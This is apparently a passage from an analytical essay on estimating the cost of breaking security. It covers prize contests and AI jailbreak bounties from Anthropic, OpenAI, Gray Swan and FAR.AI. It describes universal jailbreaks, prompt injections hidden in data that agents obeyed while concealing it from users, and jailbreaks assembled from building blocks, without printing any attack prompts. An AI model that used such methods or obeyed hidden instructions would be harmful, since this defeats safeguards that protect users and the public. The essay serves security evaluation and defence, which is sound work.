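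Companies can now run automated searches themselves and divide the cost by the number of flaws found. They can interpret the result without assuming anything about whether finders trust them or have better offers. However, the result is an average for one search method, and an attacker may have a cheaper one.

If both sides can buy searches in this way, security could become a contest over who spends more, depending on whether they find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart expected researchers who use the same techniques to find many of the same flaws, and two parties running the same AI model might do so too. In that case, a company that searched its product thoroughly before release would find and fix most of the flaws that an attacker with a similar budget could find. If the overlap stays as low as it was in Ablon and Bogart's data, the company could match the attacker's spending and still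 miss most of the flaws the attacker finds.

Spending more on finding vulnerabilities does little to protect products that nobody can repair. Ablon and Bogart pointed out that many internet-connected household devices cannot receive updates, and that old software often stays in use after the company that made it has closed. The cost of attacking these products falls as searching gets cheaper, and their owners can do little except replace them.

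## What does an unclaimed prize show?

Companies sometimes offer a prize to anyone who can break their product and, when nobody wins it, advertise the product as secure. They reason, as Schechter did, that if breaking the product cost less than the prize, somebody should have broken it and taken the money, so the cost must be higher. Schechter's example was the company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys of the cipher it sold. He thought this put a "reassuring lower bound" on the cost of breaking the cipher, and that it might have helped persuade the industry to adopt it.

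A prize contest is a weaker test than the standing reward he proposed, because it usually has one winner, a deadline and a narrow definition of success.

### An entrant's arithmetic

Suppose a security expert whose time is worth $100 an hour is deciding whether to compete for a $20,000 prize. If she were certain to win, she could justify spending up to 200 hours. But she thinks she has a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw, an even chance that nobody will beat her to it, and an even chance that the company will accept her entry and pay. Her chance of winning is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent, so the prize is worth $1,000 to her on average. That justifies only 10 hours:

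hours worth spending = chance of winning × prize ÷ value of an hour.

If the flaw takes an expert about 50 hours to find, breaking the product costs $5,000. Experts who reason as she does will stay away or give up after 10 hours, and the prize will probably go unclaimed. Anyone who then concluded that the product costs more than $20,000 to break would overstate the cost at least fourfold.

More entrants don't necessarily mean more effort. Only one of them can win, so their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent. If they judge their chances correctly and care only about the money, they will spend at most 200 hours between them, however many there are. An unclaimed $20,000 prize therefore represents at most $20,000 worth of failed work by such people in total, and none if nobody tried.

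A criminal with the same skills would search for longer, because she doesn't need to come first or persuade a judge. If the flaw is worth $20,000 to her and she has the same one-in-five chance of finding it, she can justify 40 hours of searching. The company would have to offer $80,000 to get 40 hours from the contest entrant.

Real entrants also compete out of curiosity or for reputation, and some overrate their chances, so they may put in far more time than the formula suggests. Effort can therefore be higher or lower than the size of the prize suggests, so the sponsor has to count the hours entrants spend.

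### Schneier's objections

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, his newsletter, gave three reasons why contests are a terrible way to demonstrate security.

Schneier's first objection was that the rules of these contests are generally unfair. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key, and they learn from partial breaks as well as complete ones. But contest sponsors often hand out an encrypted file, keep the cipher's design secret and pay only for the original text. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL offered a prize for recovering the text of an encrypted file. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, and everyone came to agree that it was badly flawed. Schneier also listed six secret designs that researchers broke within months of their disclosure, though some had been in wide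 use for years.

He also objected that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may all try the same things, and some may lack relevant skills. Littlewood and colleagues had a similar doubt about adding up the hours of separate attackers, but their experimenters could choose the attackers and keep records.

Finally, he thought that prizes are rarely a good incentive. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of a competent cryptanalyst's time, which he considered not enough even to read through the code. A $100,000 prize still wouldn't pay for a thorough job, and a prize would start to be interesting only at $1 million. These figures assume that the cryptanalyst is sure to win. With a 5 percent chance of winning, $10,000 justifies four hours of work and $1 million justifies ten weeks. He expected good cryptanalysts to prefer work that pays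 by the hour or that they can publish.

*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, added that someone who succeeds may not tell, because she may earn much more by waiting until the product is on sale and then using what she learned. Schneier had made a similar point with an imaginary $10,000 prize for stealing a book from his house. A burglar might get in, look around and decide to return when the house contained something worth more than the prize.

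Sponsors can deal with some of these problems. Schneier's own company was offering $10,000 for the best criticism of its cipher Twofish. The design was public and partial results counted, so the company could learn how far the best attack had got even if nobody broke the cipher. But Schneier didn't regard contests as a measure of security. He thought people should judge a system by how much analysis it had received, and that trusted ciphers had earned that trust through years of study by researchers who found them interesting or saw them in wide use.

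### RSA, qmail and Telegram

The RSA cipher depends on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. In 1977, its inventors offered $100 for factoring a 129-digit number. That year, the science writer Martin Gardner said that nobody would ever factor numbers of that length, but a team did so in 1994 (Schneier, 1998, *Essays*). The team used computers belonging to hundreds of volunteers, who were clearly not motivated by a share of the $100.

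The company RSA later ran a larger contest, with prizes of $10,000 to $200,000 for factoring numbers of increasing length. Researchers had won the two smallest prizes when RSA ended the contest in 2007. One unclaimed prize was $50,000 for a 232-digit number. A team factored that number in 2009 anyway, using nearly 2,000 years of processor time. Even at one cent per processor-hour, that would cost about $175,000, so the unclaimed $50,000 was a correct but loose lower bound on the cost of factoring it.

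Schneier considered RSA's contests fair, and thought they succeeded because researchers were already interested in factoring. The problem was public, and anyone could check an answer by multiplying. But the prizes rewarded only factoring, so they did not measure the cost of other attacks. Real attackers can also steal a key or exploit a mistake in the surrounding software, and in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt some messages protected by RSA without factoring.

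In 1997, Daniel J. Bernstein made a broader offer, promising $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail, his program for delivering email. He excluded attacks that only overload the program and problems in other software, such as the operating system. In 2005, Georgi Guninski published flaws that affected qmail on machines with a lot of memory. Bernstein rejected the claim, arguing that nobody gives the program that much memory. In 2020, the security company Qualys showed that an attacker could use one of these flaws to run programs remotely on a default installation of qmail.

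The prize went unclaimed for years partly because Bernstein, who offered it, also judged the claims. His reason for refusing to pay sounded sensible in 2005, but an independent judge might have asked how administrators actually set up the program. The prize was also weak evidence of security because $500 would have paid for only five hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. Qmail's wide use gave people better reasons to attack it, so the years without an accepted claim are more impressive than the prize alone would make them.

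In December 2013, the messaging app Telegram offered $200,000 in bitcoin to anyone who could extract a secret from messages between two of its accounts. Contestants could read the encrypted traffic but couldn't alter it or act as the server, as a government or a dishonest employee might. Moxie Marlinspike, a designer of secure messaging software, objected that even an obviously weak system could survive such a contest, and published such a system to prove it. While the contest was running, an outsider found a flaw that could have let Telegram's own server eavesdrop on private conversations. The flaw didn't meet the terms of the contest, but Telegram paid him $100,000 for finding it. The contest ended with its prize unclaimed, even though the product had been shown to have a serious flaw.

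Telegram then offered $300,000 and let contestants interfere with the traffic, but again nobody won. In 2021, academic cryptographers published four attacks on Telegram's encryption, most of them hard to carry out in practice. The attacks show that the contests had not found every flaw, though not that a contestant could have won. Anyone who could read private messages at will could also have sold the method to an exploit broker for more than Telegram's prize.

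### A week against Anthropic's filters

Anthropic let only invited people enter the first bounty for its filters. In February 2025, it let anyone attack a model protected by a less strict version of the filters. The challenge lasted a week and had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

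Anthropic counted 339 participants, who sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another's jailbreak borderline, because the entrant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the jailbreak considerably for some other questions. The other two used methods that didn't count as universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000, which was $25,000 more than it had promised, because it decided to reward the two who had qualified for neither prize.

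If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it could have reported that more than 300 people had failed to win $20,000. A reader might then have concluded that a universal jailbreak cost more than $20,000 to find. Two days later somebody had found one, though Anthropic had deliberately left the filters unchanged all week.

The entrants also worked many more hours than the prizes would justify. At $100 an hour, the promised $30,000 would pay for 300 hours, but the entrants spent about 12 times that in total, an average of 11 hours each. Schneier's economics would have led a sponsor to expect far less work.

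Anthropic gave the number of people who passed each level, which partly answers a complaint by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) about its first bounty. He was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Exactly 339 people passed the first level, so Anthropic may have left out anyone who tried it and failed. If so, more people attacked the filters than the published count suggests.

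As in the first bounty, the entrants had feedback on their answers that a real attacker would lack. This time the feedback came from an automated grader, which refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions. Anthropic estimated that 0.26 percent would have had a different result if the grader had worked properly. With only four winners, a few wrong decisions could have mattered, so Anthropic regraded the entries of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

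### OpenAI's private bounties

OpenAI has offered larger rewards for jailbreaks in biology but has published much less about what happened. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several jailbreaks. Only people OpenAI invited or accepted could take part, and the jailbreak had to work from a new chat. For GPT-5, the jailbreak also had to avoid setting off OpenAI's moderation system.

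In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) changed the rules again, reducing the number of questions to five and keeping the $25,000 reward. According to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, the bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Its announcement did not include the number of testers or hours, or whether anybody had won the earlier prizes.

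The higher reward could mean that nobody had claimed the old one, in which case OpenAI was doing roughly what Schechter suggested. But OpenAI could also have paid the old reward and wanted more reports, or decided that a jailbreak of a more capable model was worth more. Outsiders can't tell, because participants sign agreements not to disclose their findings.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but publishing the numbers of entrants, hours and winners reveals much less, and Anthropic did so for its challenge. The secrecy may also reduce the effort OpenAI gets for its money, because experts who win can't publish their work, and Schneier thought publication was one of the rewards experts preferred to prizes.

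### Gray Swan's competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest public contest of this kind. Gray Swan ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with AISI among the sponsors and judges. Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated situations, such as one where a shopping assistant must not sell a gun to a child. Entrants tried to make the agents break their rules, either by talking to them or by hiding instructions in data the agents read. An AI system judged the entries first, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

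The prizes came to $171,800. The organisers spread them over several rankings, which rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a model, so entrants could win money without beating everybody else. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. The organisers paid less than $3 per successful attack, although some successes were near copies of others.

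Gray Swan held further rounds. Its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) offered $100,000 in cash and prizes for using coding agents to break into computer networks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition, in which 464 people spent three weeks hiding instructions in material that agents read. An attack normally counted only if the agent obeyed and kept the user from noticing, which is closer to what a real attacker would want.

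| Contest | Prize money | Entrants | Attempts | Successes | Prize money per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $55,000 | 339 | over 300,000 | 4 passed all levels | $162 |
| Gray Swan and AISI, spring 2025 | $171,800 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 | $86 |
| Gray Swan, hidden instructions | $40,000 | 464 | 272,000 | 8,648 | $86 |

In both Gray Swan competitions in the table, the prize money split evenly among all entrants would have covered less than an hour of each person's time at $100 an hour. Entrants still made about 900 attempts each in the first competition and nearly 600 in the second.

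The results for Claude Opus 4.5 in the later competition come closest to an unclaimed prize. Entrants made 12,000 attempts on it and succeeded in 13 of 37 situations, leaving 24 in which no attack succeeded. That averages 324 attempts per situation, but entrants chose where to work, and some situations may have received only a handful. Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes against each model rose roughly linearly with attempts. Entrants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks when the competition ended, so it would be unwise to treat the 24 situations as secure.

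Gray Swan tried to control the analysis that Schneier complained nobody controls. It hid the models' names and gave each entrant a different order, so that people wouldn't all attack a famous model or the first on the list. Most models ended up with between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to how often a model failed. The organisers couldn't equalise skill this way, and a small group of strong entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results. OpenAI's o3 entered the spring competition late, after entrants had practised on other models, which may have made it look weaker than it was.

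Some rules in the later competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Entrants could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues also asked companies to switch off any extra filters, because they wanted to test the models themselves. But entrants could try to influence the agent only once per conversation, while a real attacker might build up an attack over several steps. The success rates can therefore be used to compare models under equal conditions, but not to determine the cost of attacking the finished products.

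### What makes a contest informative

The US standards agency NIST views such competitions more favorably than Schneier does, calling them a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. Both views are reasonable, because the newer contests produce records that the old ones lacked. Suppose two companies each have an unclaimed $20,000 prize, but two people spent an evening on one and 300 people spent a total of 3,000 hours on the other. The second result is stronger evidence of security, but only the participation figures show this. A sponsor should also publish how the hours were distributed, since 3,000 hours could be ten hours from each of 300 beginners or a month and a half of full-time work from each of a dozen specialists.

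The rules should allow whatever a real attacker could do, and an independent judge should decide disputed claims. Telegram's first contest and Bernstein's offer each failed to meet one of these conditions. If the sponsor is testing an AI product, entrants should attack a version that has the same filters as the one customers use. Paying for partial results, as Schneier did, gives entrants a reason to report them. Prize design also affects what entrants search for. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a contest against five defences in which the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, and anyone who found a shorter one could take over the prize. That gave entrants a reason to keep refining attacks on challenges they had already beaten instead of trying the ones that nobody had.

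Repeating a contest gives new people and new methods a chance, which matters because attackers improve. Dziemian and colleagues intended to hold theirs regularly, with new situations and the latest models each time. This stops companies from preparing for known tests, but it makes the rounds hard to compare. If the success rate falls, the models may have improved or the new situations may be harder. The organisers could tell which by including the same old model and the same few secret situations in every round. For example, if entrants broke the old model twice as fast as they had a year earlier, a new model that lasted as long as its predecessor did then would be the stronger of the two.

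A prize should also be at least as large as what an attacker would gain. It should be larger if entrants doubt that they will come first or be paid, as the expert did when she needed $80,000 to match a criminal's $20,000. A company can estimate an attacker's gain from stolen money or a saleable exploit, but nobody can put a sensible price on help with a biological weapon. A company testing for such help may learn more by hiring specialists for a fixed number of hours and recording how far they get.

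## What can be concluded from a search that finds nothing?

Suppose a company hires specialists to attack its product for a fixed number of hours, and they find nothing. How much this should reassure the company depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the specialists would have found a flaw if the product had one.

Imagine 200 products, of which 100 have a flaw that an attacker could find and 100 don't. Someone who knows nothing else about one of these products should put the chance of a flaw at 50 percent. If the specialists catch 90 percent of the flawed products, they miss 10. They then report no findings for 110 products, of which 10 are flawed, so the chance that any one of the 110 has a flaw is about 9 percent. If they catch only 10 percent, they report no findings for 190 products, of which 90 are flawed, and the chance is still about 47 percent. Bayes' rule,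 the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same results:

belief after = b(1 − d) ÷ (1 − bd),

where b is the belief beforehand that a flaw exists and d is the detection probability.

The conclusion also depends on how likely a flaw seemed before the search. By December 2025, according to Davies, AISI had broken every AI system it had tested, so a starting probability of 50 percent is generous to a new chatbot. With a starting probability of 95 percent, the chance of a flaw after a search that finds nothing is 66 percent if the search had a 90 percent chance of detecting one, and 94 percent if it had a 10 percent chance.

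A second empty search adds to the company's confidence only if it could have found something the first one missed. Suppose the company initially puts the probability of a flaw at 50 percent. Two empty searches that each catch 90 percent of flaws, independently of each other, reduce that to about 1 percent. If the second team uses the same methods and overlooks the same flaws, the probability stays at about 9 percent, where the first search left it.

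The company can estimate the detection probability by planting flaws in a copy of its product and counting how many the specialists find. If they find 18 out of 20, the estimate is 90 percent. But people can only plant flaws they can think of, so planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones programmers leave by accident.

### Detection and effort

The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed a theory of search for the US Navy during the Second World War. In its simplest case, an aircraft flies at random over a patch of sea, looking for a submarine. By the time it has looked at an area equal to the whole patch, it has covered some parts more than once and missed about 37 percent, so its chance of having found the submarine is 63 percent. After twice as much flying the chance is 86 percent, and after three times as much it is 95 percent. The general formula is

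d = 1 − exp(−e/m),

where e is the effort spent and m is the average effort needed to find the target. This is the constant breach rate that Littlewood and colleagues considered, applied to searchers who have failed so far.

On this curve, a search has a 10 percent chance of success after about a tenth of the average effort and a 90 percent chance after 2.3 times the average. The strong search in the first example therefore takes about 22 times as much effort as the weak one. If experts need an average of 40 hours to find a flaw, a four-hour search has about a 10 percent chance of finding it, and a search needs 92 hours to reach 90 percent.

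In practice nobody knows m, the quantity a buyer most wants to know, but an empty search gives some information about it. Suppose that a flaw exists and that m, the average effort to find it, is equally likely to be 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 hours. After 100 hours without success, the probability that m is 10 hours falls from 25 to about 0.002 percent, and the probability that it is 100 hours falls to 16 percent. The probabilities of 1,000 and 10,000 hours rise to 40 and 44 percent. The search almost rules out an average of 10 hours, but it hardly helps to distinguish 1,000 hours from 10,000.

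The curve also gives a lower bound without any starting beliefs. If the average were less than a third of the effort already spent, a search this long would have had less than a 5 percent chance of failing. One can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that

m is at least e/3.

If testers search for 100 hours and find nothing, the result supports a claim that finding a failure takes at least about 33 hours on average. In Anthropic's first bounty, testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding anything the researchers counted as a universal jailbreak. Similar testers using the same methods would therefore probably need at least about 1,600 hours on average to find one. This bound doesn't apply to more skilled testers.

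### The rule of three

Automated attacks come in separate attempts, so it is easier to count attempts than hours. Suppose each of n attempts, chosen at random, succeeds with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, as in the repeated-attempts formula. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with complete failure is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

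(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95 percent confidence, the success rate is below about 0.3 percent after 1,000 attempts without a success, and below about three in a million after a million such attempts.

The rule assumes that the testers drew their attempts at random from the same source as the attempts they want to make claims about, which is often untrue in software. Fuzzing is automated random testing, in which one program feeds another millions of generated inputs and records any crashes. For cases where fuzzing has found no errors, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) proposes estimating the chance that the next input will reach code that no earlier input reached, and treating that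 as an upper limit on the chance of finding a flaw.

A simple way to estimate the chance that a fuzzer's next input will reach new code is to count the pieces of code that exactly one input has reached and divide by the number of inputs. If 30 pieces of code have been reached exactly once after a million inputs, the chance is about 30 in a million. This works if the fuzzer generates every input in the same way. But many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and generate variations on them, so their chance of hitting a particular flaw rises as they run. Böhme and colleagues found that the simple estimates then substantially understate the remaining risk, and that an engineer who relies on them might stop testing far too early.

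The estimate also assumes that hitting a flaw counts as reaching something new, and it applies only to the fuzzer's next input. An attacker who has read the program's code can choose an input that the fuzzer would almost never generate.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a search that found nothing on two leading models, in enough detail to check it against these rules. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. Software then combined the blocks into complete attacks, called variants. The blocks allow more than 100 million valid variants.

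Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 of these, the 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks mentioned earlier. One experienced red-teamer built the expert-guided set, favouring blocks that had tended to work before. Both sets covered the 23 main strategies about evenly.

They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical questions that did not reveal any bad intent, and half were openly malicious. Sending every request with every variant to four models would have taken more than two million requests, so they tested in three stages:

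| Stage | Requests per subject | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | 8 | 50% |
| Second screen | 24 | 50% |
| Final test | 72 | 75% |

A variant could advance for one model and subject but not for another. The first screen loses few good attacks, because a variant that works on 75 percent of requests has a 97 percent chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

Three automated graders counted an answer as harmful only if it complied with the request, was relevant to it and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist. Timm and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with people's on 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the harmless answers as harmful, but they missed 23.6 percent of the harmful ones, including a third of those in biology.

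These misses reduce the detection probability of the whole search. If the graders missed the same share for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and fail the final test. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, because hundreds of variants passed. Still, some jailbreaks near the threshold probably failed because of grader misses. Timm and colleagues argue that the error rates are similar enough across models that the comparison still holds. But the checked answers from Claude and GPT models included no genuine jailbreaks, so the evidence for similar miss rates comes only from Gemini and Grok.

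The results divided the models into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-built variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The random search would have needed only 46 variants to have a 95 percent chance of breaking Grok, and 165 for Gemini. Three of the expert's variants would have been enough for Grok and five for Gemini. If Fable 5 or Sol had been as weak as Gemini, the chance that 1,000 random variants would all fail would have been less than one in ten million. Timm and colleagues ran the first screen on Fable 5 and Sol with less reasoning than they used for Grok and Gemini, which should, if anything, have made Fable 5 and Sol easier to break.

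For Grok and Gemini, the expert's variants tended to succeed in the same subjects as the random ones. Timm and colleagues concluded that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective but did not uncover a different kind of weakness. The expert relied on a few effective building blocks, while the random search also used many that had little effect or made attacks worse. An expert with the same blocks can therefore break a weak model more cheaply than a random search can.

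Fable 5 and Sol could still have a good many flaws despite their zeros. The table shows how much the random search should change someone's belief if they started out thinking it equally likely that a given share of the 100 million variants works and that none does.

| Share of variants that work | Number that work | Chance that 1,000 random variants all fail | Belief after the search, starting from 50% |
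|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 300,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 37% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 90% | 48% |

A search that finds nothing can be strong evidence that a model isn't vulnerable to a million variants of an attack, but almost no evidence about whether it is vulnerable to 10,000, and an attacker needs only one.

By the rule of three, the expert's 500 failures also imply that fewer than 0.6 percent of the variants the expert would build work on either model. If the expert's twelvefold advantage against Grok also holds against the two stronger models, fewer than about 0.05 percent of random variants work, which could still be as many as 50,000 variants. But nobody knows whether that advantage carries over to a model hardened against the techniques the expert knows.

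### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI used two methods to convert these results into dollars. The headline figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, come from the simpler method, which divides the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each figure by the number of jailbreaks suggests that the search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

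The second method estimates what an attacker would pay to find her first universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues assume that she tries variants one at a time, puts each through a cheap screen, fully tests the ones that pass, and stops at the first success. Her expected cost is

cost = c × t × N × r.

Here c is the average price of one request, which depends on the model's price and the length of its answers. N is the average number of variants she must try for each one that works, and t is the average number of requests she spends on a variant. If she screens with 8 requests and needs 103 for a full test, then

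t = 8 + s × (103 − 8),

where s is the share of variants that pass the screen. Timm and colleagues chose 103 because that many requests are enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent of the time. The test accepts the weaker one at most 5 percent of the time and the stronger one 80 percent of the time.

The last factor, r, corrects for near copies. It is 1 if the successful variants are unrelated and grows as they share more building blocks. Timm and colleagues think ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas would.

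Suppose a request costs 10 cents, 5 percent of variants pass the screen and one in 50 works. On average, the attacker then makes 12.75 requests per variant and tries 50 variants, which costs about $64. If the successful variants are so alike that r is 2, the estimate doubles to $128.

The correction for copies is hard to justify for this attacker. If 20 variants in 1,000 work and she draws them at random, she will need about 50 draws whether or not the 20 resemble one another. Copies do matter to a defender, who can block several with one repair, and they make the estimate of N less certain.

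The two methods give quite different prices for the same weakness. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok in cyber at $24, while the formula puts it at $206. For the four subjects in which the search broke Grok, the formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues say the choice of method changes the amounts but not the ranking of the models, and their results support this.

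### Where the $14,200 comes from

The formula gives an infinite N when no variant works, so Timm and colleagues used the highest success rate that the rule of three allows. With 1,000 variants and no success, N becomes 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 334. They reported a cost of more than $14,200 and wrote that they were 95 percent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, if a universal jailbreak existed at all. The public announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gave the cost as "above $14,200 and rising".

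The bound is the same for every subject on Fable 5 and Sol, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, where the search also found nothing. The formula includes the price of a request, which should differ between models. It evidently did for Grok and Gemini, since the search cost more on Gemini even though fewer variants survived to the later, longer tests. Identical bounds for all four models suggest that the calculation used one price for all of them. If N was 334 and each variant received 103 requests, that price was about 41 cents per request, whereas the search cost at most 9 cents per request on Grok and at most 13 cents on Gemini.

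The bound also hardly changes when the attacker screens variants before running the full test. Timm and colleagues report $14,200 without a screen, $13,900 with a one-request screen and $14,200 with a 30-request screen. For Grok, by contrast, the formula's median cost falls from $925 without a screen to $164 with the eight-request screen, and for Gemini it falls from $3,300 to $393. Screening should save even more on a model where almost everything fails, because the attacker would rarely need the full test.

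The figures look as if they include the cost of 103 requests for every variant, even those that fail the screen. Timm and colleagues don't explain this. If nearly all variants failed the eight-request screen, the formula would give 334 × 8 × $0.41, or about $1,100.

The e/3 rule gives the same answer. In the first stage, the random search sent each model 8,000 requests per subject. At 41 cents each, those requests would cost about $3,300, and a failed search at that cost supports a lower bound of $1,100. To support a bound of $14,200 for one subject, FAR.AI would have had to spend about $42,600 on that subject. It did not publish what it spent on Fable 5 and Sol, but 8,000 requests would have had to cost more than $5 each to reach that total.

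Dollar figures are a poor way to compare the models as long as the price of a request is uncertain. The number of variants tried for each universal jailbreak avoids the problem:

| Model | Random variants per universal jailbreak | Expert-built variants per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 16 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | at least 334 | at least 167 |

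The random search shows that the two strongest models are at least 21 times as hard to break as Grok and at least six times as hard as Gemini. FAR.AI's "more than a hundredfold" compares the $58 average with the $14,200 bound, but the random search alone doesn't support so large a gap. The expert's variants raise the minimum gap to 128 times for Grok and 77 times for Gemini. The true gaps could be much larger, because nobody has found how much it costs to break the two strongest models.

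### An average is not a minimum

Even a correct calculation would not have shown that an attacker must spend $14,200. The formula gives an expected cost, and a random searcher often succeeds before spending that much. On the exponential curve, if the average were exactly $14,200, 63 percent of searchers would succeed before spending it, half within about $9,800, one in ten within $1,500 and one in twenty within about $730.

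An attacker's small chance of success matters most when many people search. If 100 attackers each spent $730, about five of them would find a universal jailbreak, and once one of them published it, everyone else could use it. The group would have spent $73,000, but the lucky five would each have paid no more than $730. Schechter's definition averages over lucky and unlucky attackers, but a company that advertises a minimum price to break its model is promising that even the luckiest attacker will pay at least that much.

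The bound also applies only to someone who has FAR.AI's toolkit and draws variants from its collection at random. For anyone else, Timm and colleagues recommend using their prices to compare models, not as absolute prices. A skilled attacker would spend less if she knew which variants to try. An attacker without the toolkit might spend more, because she would first have to pay to build something similar.

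### What the search left out

FAR.AI sent fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because these need a separate search against each model, which is too expensive to repeat across hundreds of requests and variants. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The search therefore omitted the most relevant kind of attack for the two models on which it found nothing. Adaptation can make a large difference. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that success rates against Claude models rose from the low single digits to between 11 and 16 percent once attackers could adapt over a conversation.

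In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that with enough effort his team could still find universal jailbreaks in all these models, including the two. Finding them in the leading models took weeks. Two weeks of an expert's time at $200 an hour would cost $16,000. This is close to $14,200 only by coincidence, since the $16,000 is for labour and the $14,200 is for computing.

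Someone who shares Gleave's view is almost certain from the start that a universal jailbreak exists, and remains so after the empty search. But the search should change her view of who can find one. People who combine known techniques at random will probably fail against Fable 5 and Sol unless they spend far more than they would on Grok. Gleave doubted that a group such as Boko Haram, which has trained members to jailbreak AI models, had the expertise to break the leading ones, but he thought a government or a well-funded criminal gang could.

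Two earlier jailbreaks could have tested how much FAR.AI's search would miss. In the spring, AISI took six hours to find one of them, a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on GPT-5.5. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 29 June, after OpenAI had updated its safeguards, and found no universal jailbreak in any subject. Either the update blocked AISI's jailbreak and everything like it, or FAR.AI's search could not find jailbreaks of that kind.

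Claude Fable 5 is a similar case. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted access to the model in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June after the problem had been addressed. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI could check whether FAR.AI's search misses known flaws by running its 1,500 variants on the versions with the known jailbreaks. If the search found nothing there either, it would be unlikely to detect such flaws, and finding nothing on the current versions would be much weaker evidence that they are secure.

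## Why can a defence look costlier to break than it is?

A search can find nothing because a safeguard is strong, or because the company designed the safeguard to block the methods used in that search. Companies often improve their safeguards by hiring a red team and then repairing the failures it finds, or training the model to refuse similar requests. When the same team returns, its best methods no longer work, so it finds fewer failures and spends more hours on each. But someone who uses methods the team never tried may need no more time than before.

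Machine-learning researchers call a more general form of this problem overfitting. A program overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A safeguard can overfit to a red team, and the company won't notice if it uses the same team to measure the improvement.

### Two families of attack

Suppose every attack on a chatbot belongs to one of two families, A and B. Someone who uses only family A needs 10 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and someone who uses only family B needs 40. The company's red team knows family A best and spends nine tenths of its time on it. With a constant breach rate for each family, the team's overall rate is

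0.9 ÷ 10 + 0.1 ÷ 40 = 0.0925 breaches per hour,

which means about 11 hours per breach.

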